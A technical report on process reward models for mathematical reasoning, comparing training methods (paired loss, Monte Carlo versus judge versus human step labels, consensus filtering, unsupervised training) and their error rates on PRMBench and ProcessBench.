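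The size of the bias also depends on the test. On ProcessBench, the same Qwen PRM found the first error in 62.7% of flawed solutions. It did about twice as well as on PRMBench, even though finding the first error is a stricter task than rejecting a wrong step. This is partly because PRMBench also counts redundant steps and steps that build on an earlier error as errors. The errors GPT-4o planted in PRMBench may also be harder to spot than the natural ones in ProcessBench.

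Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to the balance of labels in training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of step labels are "correct", although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. For example, a ten-step solution that fails only at the last step counts as an incorrect solution but still contributes nine "correct" labels.

The usual training method, cross-entropy, turns this imbalance into a bias. For each labelled step, the PRM pays a penalty, or loss, of

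−log(score) if the step is correct, and −log(1 − score) if it is wrong

Suppose 73.1% of the steps in a group are correct, but a PRM cannot tell which ones. It minimises its average loss by giving every step in the group a score of 0.731. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that such a step is correct, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the PRM accepts all the wrong steps.

This explanation is plausible, but it does not fully account for the results. According to Liu and colleagues, the training data for Qwen's PRMs came from solutions by Qwen's own models, so the balance of labels in PRM800K cannot directly explain the bias of a Qwen PRM. Agrawal and colleagues also gave that PRM further cross-entropy training on balanced pairs of one correct and one wrong step, and the share of wrong steps it accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. Balanced data might help more if a developer used it from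 the start.

### Training on pairs of steps

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, called PRISM, trains a PRM to compare steps. Each training example consists of a problem, the opening steps of a solution, and two candidates for the next step, one correct and one wrong. For the triangle problem, the candidates might be sin D = EF/DF and sin D = EF/DE. If the PRM gives them scores of r_pos and r_neg, the loss is

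−log σ(r_pos − r_neg), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and falls as the correct step's lead grows. Three pairs of scores show how this differs from cross-entropy.

| Score of correct step | Score of wrong step | Cross-entropy loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.51 | 0.72 |

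Only the last pair is in the wrong order, yet it has the lowest cross-entropy loss. The paired loss is highest for that pair, as it should be if the scores are used to choose between steps. It is the same for the other two pairs, although a cut-off of 0.5 would accept both steps of one pair and reject both steps of the other. The paired loss therefore does not keep the scores of correct steps above a fixed cut-off.

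PRM800K's human labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as the wrong candidates. In a correct solution to the triangle problem, for example, the step after the given facts is sin D = EF/DF. The later step DF = 10 can serve as its wrong counterpart, because the solver has not yet derived it. Such a step is a "hard negative", a wrong candidate that is difficult to distinguish from the right one, since it uses the right symbols and may even be true. Steps from unrelated problems would be too easy to reject, and artificial errors might contain patterns that a PRM could learn instead of the mathematics. These additions brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without anyone having to label new steps.

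The last part of the recipe is a curriculum that presents easy pairs before hard ones. Training starts with pairs in which the PRM scores the correct step 0.5 to 1 higher than the other step, then moves to gaps of 0.3–0.5, 0.2–0.3 and finally 0.1–0.2. About 132,000 pairs fall into these four bands.

The curriculum leaves out every pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the correct one, because Agrawal and colleagues consider these pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. This means it never trains directly on the worst cases of error neglect.

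### What the retraining changed

The results on PRMBench show how much each part of the recipe contributed to the retrained Qwen PRM.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 95.4 | 65.5 |
| Cross-entropy, with later steps as negatives | 67.0 | 94.0 | 65.6 |
| Paired loss, 12,000 pairs from human labels | 61.1 | 92.4 | 67.0 |
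| The same, with the curriculum | 60.6 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Full recipe, 132,000 pairs | 47.1 | 87.3 | 68.0 |

The full recipe reduced the share of wrong steps that were accepted by 22 percentage points. The paired loss alone accounts for about 8 points, and the curriculum made little difference. Most of the improvement came from combining the paired loss with the larger set of pairs, with later steps as negatives. The same additions had almost no effect under cross-entropy.

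The retrained PRM also over-criticised more, rejecting 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.6%. Agrawal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but correct steps outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one, so in 100 average PRMBench solutions the retrained PRM would catch about 47 more wrong steps and reject about 91 more correct ones. The researchers accept this trade-off because they expect wrongly accepted steps to do more harm in search and training than wrongly rejected ones.

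Agrawal and colleagues compared the two PRMs over a range of cut-offs, and the retrained one gave a better trade-off between the two kinds of error, so the change is more than a stricter cut-off. Their mathematical explanation is weaker. They assume that paired training, compared with cross-entropy, raises the scores of all correct steps and lowers those of all wrong steps by the same amount. If that were true, the retrained PRM would accept at least as many correct steps as the one trained with cross-entropy, but it accepted 87.3% of them, compared with 94.0%.

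The improvement is also uneven across error types. The PRMScore for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, and the scores for redundancy and missing conditions each rose by between 4 and 5 points. The average for the soundness group, which covers false statements and contradictions, stayed at 71.0. A PRM trained on steps that come too early may learn to detect premature or circular steps, but that would not necessarily help it detect that DE is not the hypotenuse.

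Results on solutions with natural errors are less encouraging. The table shows results for three of ProcessBench's four problem sets, before retraining and after the last reported round.

| Problem set | Flawless solutions accepted (%) | First errors found (%) | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K) | 96.4 → 93.8 | 71.0 → 73.4 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| Competition (MATH) | 91.1 → 82.0 | 67.0 → 72.6 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
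| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 85.5 → 72.6 | 54.6 → 58.5 | 66.7 → 64.8 |

The paper's headings for the first two measures appear to be swapped. This report switches them back because only then do the original PRM's figures match those that Zhao and colleagues reported for it. On this reading, the retrained PRM found a few more errors but rejected many more flawless solutions, especially on hard problems. Its F1 rose slightly on grade-school problems and fell on olympiad problems. The large gain on planted errors therefore did not carry over to the errors that solvers make.

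### Are later steps fair negatives?

Using valid later steps as wrong candidates could teach a PRM to penalise solvers for skipping steps. In the triangle problem, a competent solver might go straight from sin D = 0.7 and EF = 7 to DF = 10. Most readers would accept this, but the training data marks DF = 10 as the wrong next step. The order of steps can also be arbitrary. A solver who has to find x from 2x = 6 and y from 3y = 12 can start with either, but if the original solution finds x first, finding y first can still become a negative example.

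The paired loss limits the damage, because it requires only that the later step score below the one that originally came next. Scores of 0.90 for the later step and 0.95 for the original would be enough. A search that compares a small step with a leap would then choose the small step, which is often sensible. But the loss keeps rewarding a wider gap once the order is right. It falls at a rate of 0.50 per unit of difference when the scores are equal, and still at 0.27 when they are as far apart as possible, at 1 and 0. Training can therefore push a valid leap well below a cut-off.

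The results are consistent with this worry but do not prove it. Acceptance of correct steps fell from 92.8% to 87.3% when the later-step negatives were added to the training data, and scores fell more on flawless olympiad solutions than on flawless grade-school ones. But the larger dataset also meant more training, which could have lowered the scores for other reasons. The score on PRMBench's alternative correct solutions fell only slightly, from 99.7 to 98.7, so the PRM did not start rejecting unfamiliar approaches in general. Those solutions come from an early version of the reasoning model QwQ, which tends to write out its working, so they are a poor test of how the PRM handles skipped steps.

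A direct test would be to remove easy intermediate steps from correct solutions and compare the scores before and after. Neither PRMBench nor ProcessBench isolates this effect. A developer could reduce the risk by using a later step as a negative example only when a checker confirms that it depends on the missing work.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

The sine solution ends in a wrong answer, which could help a PRM detect the error. Errors are harder to detect when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,001 such cases from grade-school and competition problems. They removed a necessary fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument for the correct answer. They checked all the results by hand.

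They then asked nine reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems at length, to grade each solution from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. OpenAI's o1 caught the fewest flaws, at 25.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught the most, at 83.4%. GPT-5 caught 51.6%. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that had wrong answers. Circular reasoning was the easiest flaw for most models to catch, and all of them did poorly when an essential step was missing.

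Sun and colleagues also tested PRMs on these solutions and found similar failures, even though PRMs, unlike reasoning models, learn to score individual steps. Training on step labels is evidently not enough to make a model check whether each step is supported.

Reasoning models overlook errors partly because a correct answer makes the preceding argument look better. Sun and colleagues showed this with four models whose internal workings they could alter. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced the model's internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

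The same mechanism can only partly explain error neglect in PRMs. A PRM that reads from left to right scores the early steps before the final answer appears, so the answer cannot influence those scores unless the PRM has in effect already worked it out. The sine solution also received high scores throughout, even though its answer was wrong. The mechanism is more likely to affect the last steps of a solution, and PRMs that write out a check, which may solve the problem themselves as they do so.

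One printed case shows how a grader can fill in missing reasoning. The problem concerns a collection of 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies its answer of 20 trucks with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which appears nowhere in the solution. The verdict has some basis, because the solution does note that 20 and its double add up to 60, but this only confirms the answer and does not explain how to find it.

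Missing steps are even harder to classify. The 195 people in Sun and colleagues' comparison solved 80.8% of a set of grade-school problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, but they did little better than chance when an essential step was missing. Readers often fill in a missing step without noticing, and they may disagree about whether the gap is an error or just concise writing. A PRM trained to reject every such gap would catch more invalid arguments but also reject some solutions that mathematicians would consider complete.

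## Training labels: three ways of marking steps compared

A PRM can learn to misjudge steps from wrong training labels. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, a judge model's labels and human labels. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels picked the most right answers in best-of-N, but the one trained on human labels was best at finding errors.

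### The Qwen experiment

All the PRMs began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model for mathematics. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that computes a score at the end of each step.

The researchers gathered 860,000 solutions by earlier Qwen models and labelled them in two ways. For the Monte Carlo labels, a newer Qwen model tried to complete each solution eight times from every step. These were hard labels, so a step counted as correct if at least one attempt succeeded. For the other set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acted as a judge, reading the same solutions and marking the steps. Since the solutions are identical, any clear difference between the PRMs trained on the two sets must come from the labels.

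Two more PRMs were trained on public data, one on about 440,000 examples from Math-Shepherd with Monte Carlo labels and the other on about 264,000 from PRM800K with human labels. Comparisons with these PRMs isolate the effect of the labels less well, because the solutions they were trained on come from other solvers.

For the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets, and each PRM picked the solution with the highest product of step scores. The table's last three columns are averages over ProcessBench's four sets.

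| Labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | First errors found (%) | Flawless solutions accepted (%) | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 19.2 | 95.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 65.9 | 30.6 | 64.7 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 65.3 | 31.1 | 96.6 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 64.9 | 41.7 | 89.8 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data did worst on both tests, and the other three rank in opposite order on the two. The best-of-8 differences are small, though. Majority voting reached 66.2%, more than any of the four PRMs, and a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%. The PRM with Qwen Monte Carlo labels led the one with human labels by only one point, and more than two thirds of that lead comes from a single problem set, Minerva Math. On olympiad problems, the PRM with human labels was slightly ahead.

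The differences in judging steps are much larger. The PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels and on judge labels found about the same share of first errors, but the Monte Carlo PRM rejected 35% of flawless solutions and the other only 3%.

The PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels did much worse on harder problems. On grade-school problems, it found 62.3% of first errors, more than any of the others, and accepted 91.2% of flawless solutions. On olympiad problems, it found 12.7% and accepted 41.3%, while the PRM trained on judge labels found 24.7% and accepted 97.1%. Some first errors were missed because a PRM had wrongly flagged an earlier step.

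The judge's leniency carried over to the PRM trained on its labels, which was even more lenient. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check the ProcessBench solutions directly, it found 46.1% of first errors and accepted 93.4% of flawless solutions.

Human labels gave the best error detection with the fewest examples, despite the surplus of "correct" labels in PRM800K. The human labels all came from MATH problems, but the advantage held on harder olympiad problems.

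### Why Monte Carlo labels cause both errors

Suppose each attempt from a given step reaches the right answer with probability p. With eight independent attempts, the chance that the step gets the label "correct" is

1 − (1 − p)^8

At p = 10% this is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. The formula does not depend on whether the step is right. A correct step on a hard problem and a wrong step from which the model occasionally recovers may both have a success rate of 10%.

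| Success rate of one attempt | Chance of the label "correct" | Chance of a wrong label if the step is correct | Chance of a wrong label if the step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% | 94% |

The third column leads to over-criticism and the fourth to error neglect. When the success rate is 10%, a PRM that cannot distinguish the two kinds of step learns to score both at 0.57. A PRM that fits these labels perfectly scores a step above 0.5 whenever the success rate exceeds about 8%. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts a wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time, and rejects a correct step from which the model succeeds 5% of the time.

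Label errors also add up over a solution. If four correct steps in a row each have a success rate of 10%, all four are labelled correct only about 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled incorrect, so most such solutions would enter the training data with a correct step marked as the first error.

Neither more attempts nor a stricter rule solves the problem. With 64 attempts, a step with a 10% success rate gets the label "correct" 99.9% of the time, whether or not the step is correct. If the rule requires two successes out of eight, the chance falls to 19%, so most correct steps with that success rate get the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on 3 million examples, and results on both tests got worse as they required more successes.

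*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems with images, nevertheless found that steps labelled "correct" because of very few successes act like wrong steps mislabelled as correct, and harm training. Both findings could hold if leaving such steps out is better than relabelling them as wrong.

Comparisons with human marks support this account. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four language models make eight attempts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions, and measured how often each model solved each problem from the start. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from problems that the model seldom solved. For a stronger Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, where it could repair a mistake. A Llama model's late labels were spread more evenly across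 problems.

A stronger model may therefore not solve this, because it fails less often after correct steps but also recovers more often from wrong ones. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K and found agreement on only 61% to 67% of steps. Agreement was 61.0% using a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 63.1% using one with 32 billion.

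### Why best-of-N flatters lenient PRMs

Best-of-N tests usually check only the final answer of the chosen solution. Suppose a solver makes the earlier mistake in the rectangle problem, taking the length to be 10 cm, and then wrongly halves 7 × 10 to get an area of 35 cm². The two mistakes cancel, so the answer is right. The only other solution in the pool gives 70.

A PRM that judges steps well might score these solutions 0.10 and 0.12, so it picks the second and fails the test. A PRM that overlooks the faulty steps but recognises a plausible answer might score them 0.80 and 0.12, so it picks the first and passes. The stricter PRM also passes if the pool contains a flawless solution that it can pick, so the effect should be greatest on hard problems, where flawless solutions are scarce.

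Right answers with flawed steps are also more common on hard problems. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand, the share with flawed steps rose with difficulty. ProcessBench has 7 such cases among its 400 grade-school solutions and 259 among its 1,000 solutions from Omni-MATH, its hardest set.

The researchers then tested how often PRMs located the error in all 521 of these cases. The percentages here pool the four problem sets.

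| PRM | Errors located (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen base model, Math-Shepherd data | 3.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 14.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 16.5 |
| Qwen base model, PRM800K data | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 65.6 |

The last two are the PRMs the Qwen team released after changing its labelling method. Every other open PRM in the comparison located fewer than half of the errors.

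Tolerance of flawed steps probably explains part of the reversed ranking, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much. Measuring this would require grading the steps of the solutions each PRM picked. The tolerance may even be useful to someone who only needs the right answer.

Several older PRMs also seem to rely heavily on the answer. Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two EurusPRM models each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Under the minimum rule, that step's score becomes the score of the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N. But Monte Carlo labels could produce it without such tuning, because no continuation can succeed once a solution has stated a wrong answer.

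### Consensus filtering

As a remedy, the Qwen team labelled each solution with both Monte Carlo estimation and the judge, and kept it only if both marked the same step as the first error or both found no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these did far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 results hardly changed.

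The filter therefore saves training time but not labelling work, since developers must still label the discarded 60% of solutions both ways. It may also remove a disproportionate share of hard problems, because Monte Carlo labels are least reliable on them.

A hypothetical example shows what the filter can and cannot correct. In it, the steps have a success rate of 10%, and a judge accepts 95% of correct steps and rejects 60% of wrong ones, independently of the Monte Carlo result.

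| Labels | Correct steps with the right label | Wrong steps with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 57% | 43% |
| Judge | 95% | 60% |
| Steps on which both agree | 96% | 53% |

Filtering removes nearly all the false alarms, but many wrong steps keep the label "correct" because both methods missed them. On wrong steps, the filtered labels are less accurate than the judge's alone. The filter works better on wrong steps from which the model rarely recovers. When the model recovers 2% of the time, 90% of the wrong steps that remain after filtering have the right label.

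Zhang and colleagues later filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million and compared hard and soft labels. The two did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from wrong ones.

The released 7-billion-parameter PRM combines filtering with hard labels. On ProcessBench, it found about twice as many first errors as the PRM trained on the 860,000 Monte Carlo examples and raised far fewer false alarms. In best-of-8, it scored 67.6%, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. Some of the improvement may come from the larger dataset. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, still describes automatic step labels as less reliable than judge or human labels in some comparisons, and says consensus filtering can improve them.

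### Correcting Monte Carlo labels

Xie and colleagues corrected the labels instead of discarding them. They had a language model check whether each successful continuation reached the right answer by explicitly fixing the step being labelled, and counted it as a failure if it did. In the earlier rectangle example, the two attempts that recovered from the faulty step 2 would count as failures, and the step's hard label would change from 1 to 0.

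They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed strongly from the PRM's own score with that score, and trained again. The first correction raised the share of first errors found on ProcessBench from 20% to 35%, and the repeated training raised it to 47%. The share of flawless solutions accepted rose only from 71% to 74%. As expected, the method mainly reduces error neglect, because it filters out undeserved successes. It cannot add successes that the model never achieved, so correct steps on hard problems still get wrong labels.

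Ding and colleagues instead adjust for the difficulty of the problem. For steps close to the apparent error, they use the label

min(success rate from the step / success rate on the whole problem, 1)

A correct step with a 10% success rate gets a label of 1 if the model solves the whole problem 10% of the time. A wrong step with the same rate gets 0.125 if the model solves the problem 80% of the time. These labels are similar to GenPRM's relative-progress labels. Ding and colleagues also leave out flawed solutions to problems that the model rarely solves.

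Their PRM reached a first-error F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, but the gain may depend on the data. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corrections to Math-Shepherd's solutions, and F1 rose only from 27.8 to 29.1.

### Learning how far to trust a score

Monte Carlo labels also contain sampling noise. If the true success rate is 10%, sixteen attempts produce no successes 19% of the time, one success 33% of the time and two 27% of the time. A standard PRM learns to reproduce the observed success rate.

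BetaPRM, which Li and colleagues presented in May 2026 in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, predicts two numbers for each step. The first, μ, is the expected success rate and serves as the usual score. The second, κ, is higher when the PRM is more certain. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

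If μ is 0.6, for example, σ is 0.20 when κ is 5 and 0.05 when κ is 95. The loss is low if the predicted curve makes the observed number of successes likely. An extra penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from the observed share of successes.

To pick the best of 16 solutions, Li and colleagues score each by its average μ minus a penalty that grows with the share of uncertain steps. On four sets of problems with images, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the base model. They also used the uncertainty to stop sampling once one solution was reliably ahead and to rewrite others from doubtful steps. This cut token use by 17% to 34% and slightly improved accuracy.

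BetaPRM classified steps about as well as the standard PRM; its overall F1 changed by between −0.6 and +1.2 points. Li and colleagues do not report the two error rates separately, so one may have improved while the other worsened. κ measures confidence in a forecast of success, so if a model reliably recovers from a certain kind of mistake, BetaPRM can confidently give a high score to a step containing that mistake.

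### Training without step labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither step labels nor final answers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They take solutions from PRM800K, discard the human marks, and insert candidate marks, with a plus after each step before the supposed first error and a minus after the step with the error. The language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct then computes how likely those marks are. For the rectangle solution, suppose it gives a plus after step 1 a probability of 0.9 and a minus after step 2 a probability of 0.6. An error at step 2 then scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while "no error" scores at most 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

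The method scores about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A PRM built on the same language model is trained by reinforcement learning to propose error positions that make the marks in the whole batch likely. A batch in which every solution gets the same verdict can score very well simply because the pattern is easy to continue, so Gadetsky and colleagues penalise batches in which too many solutions are marked as having an error at the first step or no error at all.

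Compared with the same language model judging solutions one at a time, learning without labels raised the share of first errors found on ProcessBench from 28% to 39%, and the share of flawless solutions accepted from 57% to 66%. It still over-criticised, rejecting 34% of flawless solutions. The Qwen team's PRM, trained with human labels and built on a smaller model, accepted 90% of flawless solutions and found slightly more errors.

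In best-of-8, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% on three problem sets, while the supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. The similar scores may instead mean that best-of-8 barely distinguishes good PRMs from bad ones. Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 60.4% and 60.6% in the same comparison, although their first-error F1 scores on ProcessBench are 31.5 and 73.5.

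Jia and colleagues' method, published in June 2026, uses final answers but no step labels. It starts from the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The PRM predicts the probability p that an error has occurred by each step, and the method combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

prediction = Σ w × p, where each weight w is proportional to e^(p/α)

Training compares this prediction with whether the final answer was wrong. Steps with a higher p get more weight, and a smaller α makes the difference in weight larger. If the three steps of a solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their plain average is 0.40. The prediction is 0.54 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2, and it approaches the maximum of 0.9 as α approaches zero.

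Using the maximum itself failed in practice. The PRM learned to predict almost no chance of error until the last step, where the answer reveals the error. Giving every step at least a little weight makes the PRM less likely to learn this shortcut.

Jia and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions and compared the results with PRMs trained on the Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions.

| Base model | First errors found (%) | Flawless solutions accepted (%) |
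|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 18.0 → 27.8 | 94.7 → 88.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.8 → 27.6 | 92.3 → 59.0 |

The method reduced error neglect but increased over-criticism, especially with the smaller Llama model. A correct early step in a failed solution receives part of the penalty for the failure, and a higher α spreads that penalty more widely. Jia and colleagues chose α = 1 because it worked best on one of ProcessBench's four problem sets, so the results for that set may be slightly inflated.

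They acknowledge that their PRMs still trail those trained on human step labels. Some of the gap may come from using final answers as labels, since a flawed solution with the right answer is labelled correct. To test this, they trained another PRM on whole-solution labels derived from PRM800K's human marks. Its F1 was 64.3, close to that of a PRM trained on the step labels themselves. They then replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct, and F1 fell only to 62.0. But on the hardest problems, the share of right answers reached through flawed steps may be well above a fifth.

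## Localisation bias: a geometry solution in which the blame is misplaced

Liu and colleagues take their example of localisation bias from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A triangle ABC with sides AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10 is inscribed in a circle. The tangents to the circle at B and C meet at D, and the line AD meets the circle again at P. The task is to write the length AP as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n.

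A short solution uses the midpoint M of BC. Line AD is the reflection of line AM in the bisector of angle A, so triangles ABP and AMC are similar and AP/AC = AB/AM. Since AM = ½√(2 × 5² + 2 × 10² − 9²) = 13/2, AP = (5 × 10) ÷ (13/2) = 100/13, and the answer is 100 + 13 = 113.

The solver answers 157. It writes three long steps, which the PRM scores at 0.20, 0.66 and 0.92.

| Step | Score | Statement | Correct? |
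|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | DB = DC, because both are tangents from D | Yes |
| 1 | 0.20 | D is the excentre opposite A | No, this holds only in an equilateral triangle |
| 2 | 0.66 | AD bisects the angle at A | No, this would require AB = AC |
| 2 | 0.66 | BD/DC = AB/AC = 1/2 | No, step 1 has just said that BD = DC |
| 2 | 0.66 | BD + DC = 9, so each is 9/2 | No, D is not on BC, and each is 225/22, or about 10.2 |
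| 3 | 0.92 | DA × DP = 81/4 | No, the product is about 104.6 |
| 3 | 0.92 | DA = 90/13, or about 6.9 | No, DA is 325/22, or about 14.8 |
| 3 | 0.92 | AP = AD + DP | No, P lies between A and D, so AP = AD − DP |
| 3 | 0.92 | AP = 81/(4 × DA) = 117/40 | No, this expression would give DP |

The excentre in step 1 is the centre of the circle that touches BC from outside the triangle and touches the extensions of the other two sides.

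The high score for step 3 is hard to defend, even for a PRM that only checks whether a step follows from earlier ones. The solver quotes a formula for the length of an angle bisector, which would give about 5.7, but uses 90/13 instead. It states that AP = AD + DP and then ignores the equation. Its result of AP = 117/40, or about 2.9, is also impossible, because AP crosses BC, which is about 5 units from A at its nearest point.

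### Is the blame really misplaced?

Liu and colleagues describe localisation bias as low scores on steps "that are not where the critical errors actually occur". In this solution, the PRM gives its lowest score to step 1, which contains the first false statement, so someone looking for the first error would choose the same step. Step 1 is also the only step that the PRM rejects with a cut-off of 0.5.

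The false statement in step 1 also matters to the rest of the solution. An excentre lies on the bisector of the opposite angle, so if D were the excentre, AD would bisect the angle at A, as step 2 assumes. The example is therefore better evidence of error neglect than of localisation bias, because the PRM gives high scores to two steps full of mistakes.

The solution has a first error but no single decisive one, because no single correction gives the right answer. With the correct value of BD and everything else unchanged, the solver's method gives an AP of about 15.1. With the correct values of both BD and DA, it gives 7.1, which is the length of DP. These results count against defending the original description on the grounds that the excentre is a passing remark and the critical errors are the wrong lengths in the later steps.

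Deleting the excentre claim from step 1 could show whether the PRM responded to it, since the rest of the step is correct. If the score stayed near 0.20, this would be a clear case of localisation bias, while a sharp rise would show that the PRM had found the error.

The order of the scores is also a problem. Jia and colleagues treat correctness as a property of everything written so far, not of isolated steps. Once a solution contains an error, every longer version contains it too, so the probability that the solution is free of errors can never rise. Scores that climb from 0.20 to 0.92 therefore cannot be consistent estimates of that probability. The predicted chance of eventual success could rise if the solver corrected itself, but this solver never does. The minimum rule limits the damage by scoring the whole solution at 0.20, while the last-score rule gives it 0.92.

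For comparison, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives scores for a solution that first goes wrong in its third step. The scores stay high and nearly level for the first two steps, then fall sharply at the third, and scores for individual tokens show where in that step the error begins. This is one chosen illustration, and a single example, good or bad, is little evidence of how often scores locate errors correctly.

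### How ProcessBench tests for the first error

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench, the main test of whether a model can locate errors. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public collections. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so a PRM has to judge solutions in several styles.

For each collection, the researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who first had to pass an examination, then looked for the earliest wrong step. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition or justification. The experts hesitated on hard problems they were unsure how to solve, so the researchers also gave them reference solutions.

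Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. They also dropped the cases, under 1%, in which the final answer was wrong but the experts found no error.

| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Flawless solutions | First three experts agreed, flawed (%) | First three experts agreed, flawless (%) |
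|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school) | 207 | 193 | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| MATH (competition) | 594 | 406 | 59.4 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 52.8 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 759 | 241 | 47.8 | 80.1 |

Experts found it much easier to agree that a solution was flawless than to agree on where a flawed one first went wrong. In the hardest set, the first three experts were unanimous on fewer than half of the flawed solutions, even after the researchers removed the solutions on which people disagreed most. Some of a PRM's apparent errors in placing blame may therefore reflect real ambiguity. Removing those solutions may also have made the benchmark easier than ordinary use.

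In one printed case, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. In the third step, the solver uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos(−28°). The fourth step correctly simplifies this to cos 28°. The experts marked the third step as the first error. A PRM that accepts the third step and rejects the fourth gets no credit, even though it places the error only one step late.

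Under this all-or-nothing rule, blaming a step near the error counts the same as blaming one at the other end of the solution. For an eight-step solution, a random guess among the steps and "no error" would be right 11% of the time.

The first results were poor for PRMs. The table shows first-error F1, averaged over the four problem sets.

| Model | How it was used | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
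| o1-mini | General model, prompted | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | General model, prompted | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | General model, prompted | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | PRM | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | PRM | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | General model, prompted | 19.9 |

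All models did worse on harder problems. The fourth and last rows start from the same language model, which got an F1 of 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find errors and 56.5 when they fine-tuned it on human step labels, so a PRM of this size benefits greatly from training. But the best general models still scored much higher than every PRM.

The comparison favours the general models. They can write out their reasoning before answering, and the open ones judged each solution eight times, with a majority vote deciding the answer. The general models also read the whole solution before choosing a step, while most PRMs score each step without seeing what follows it.

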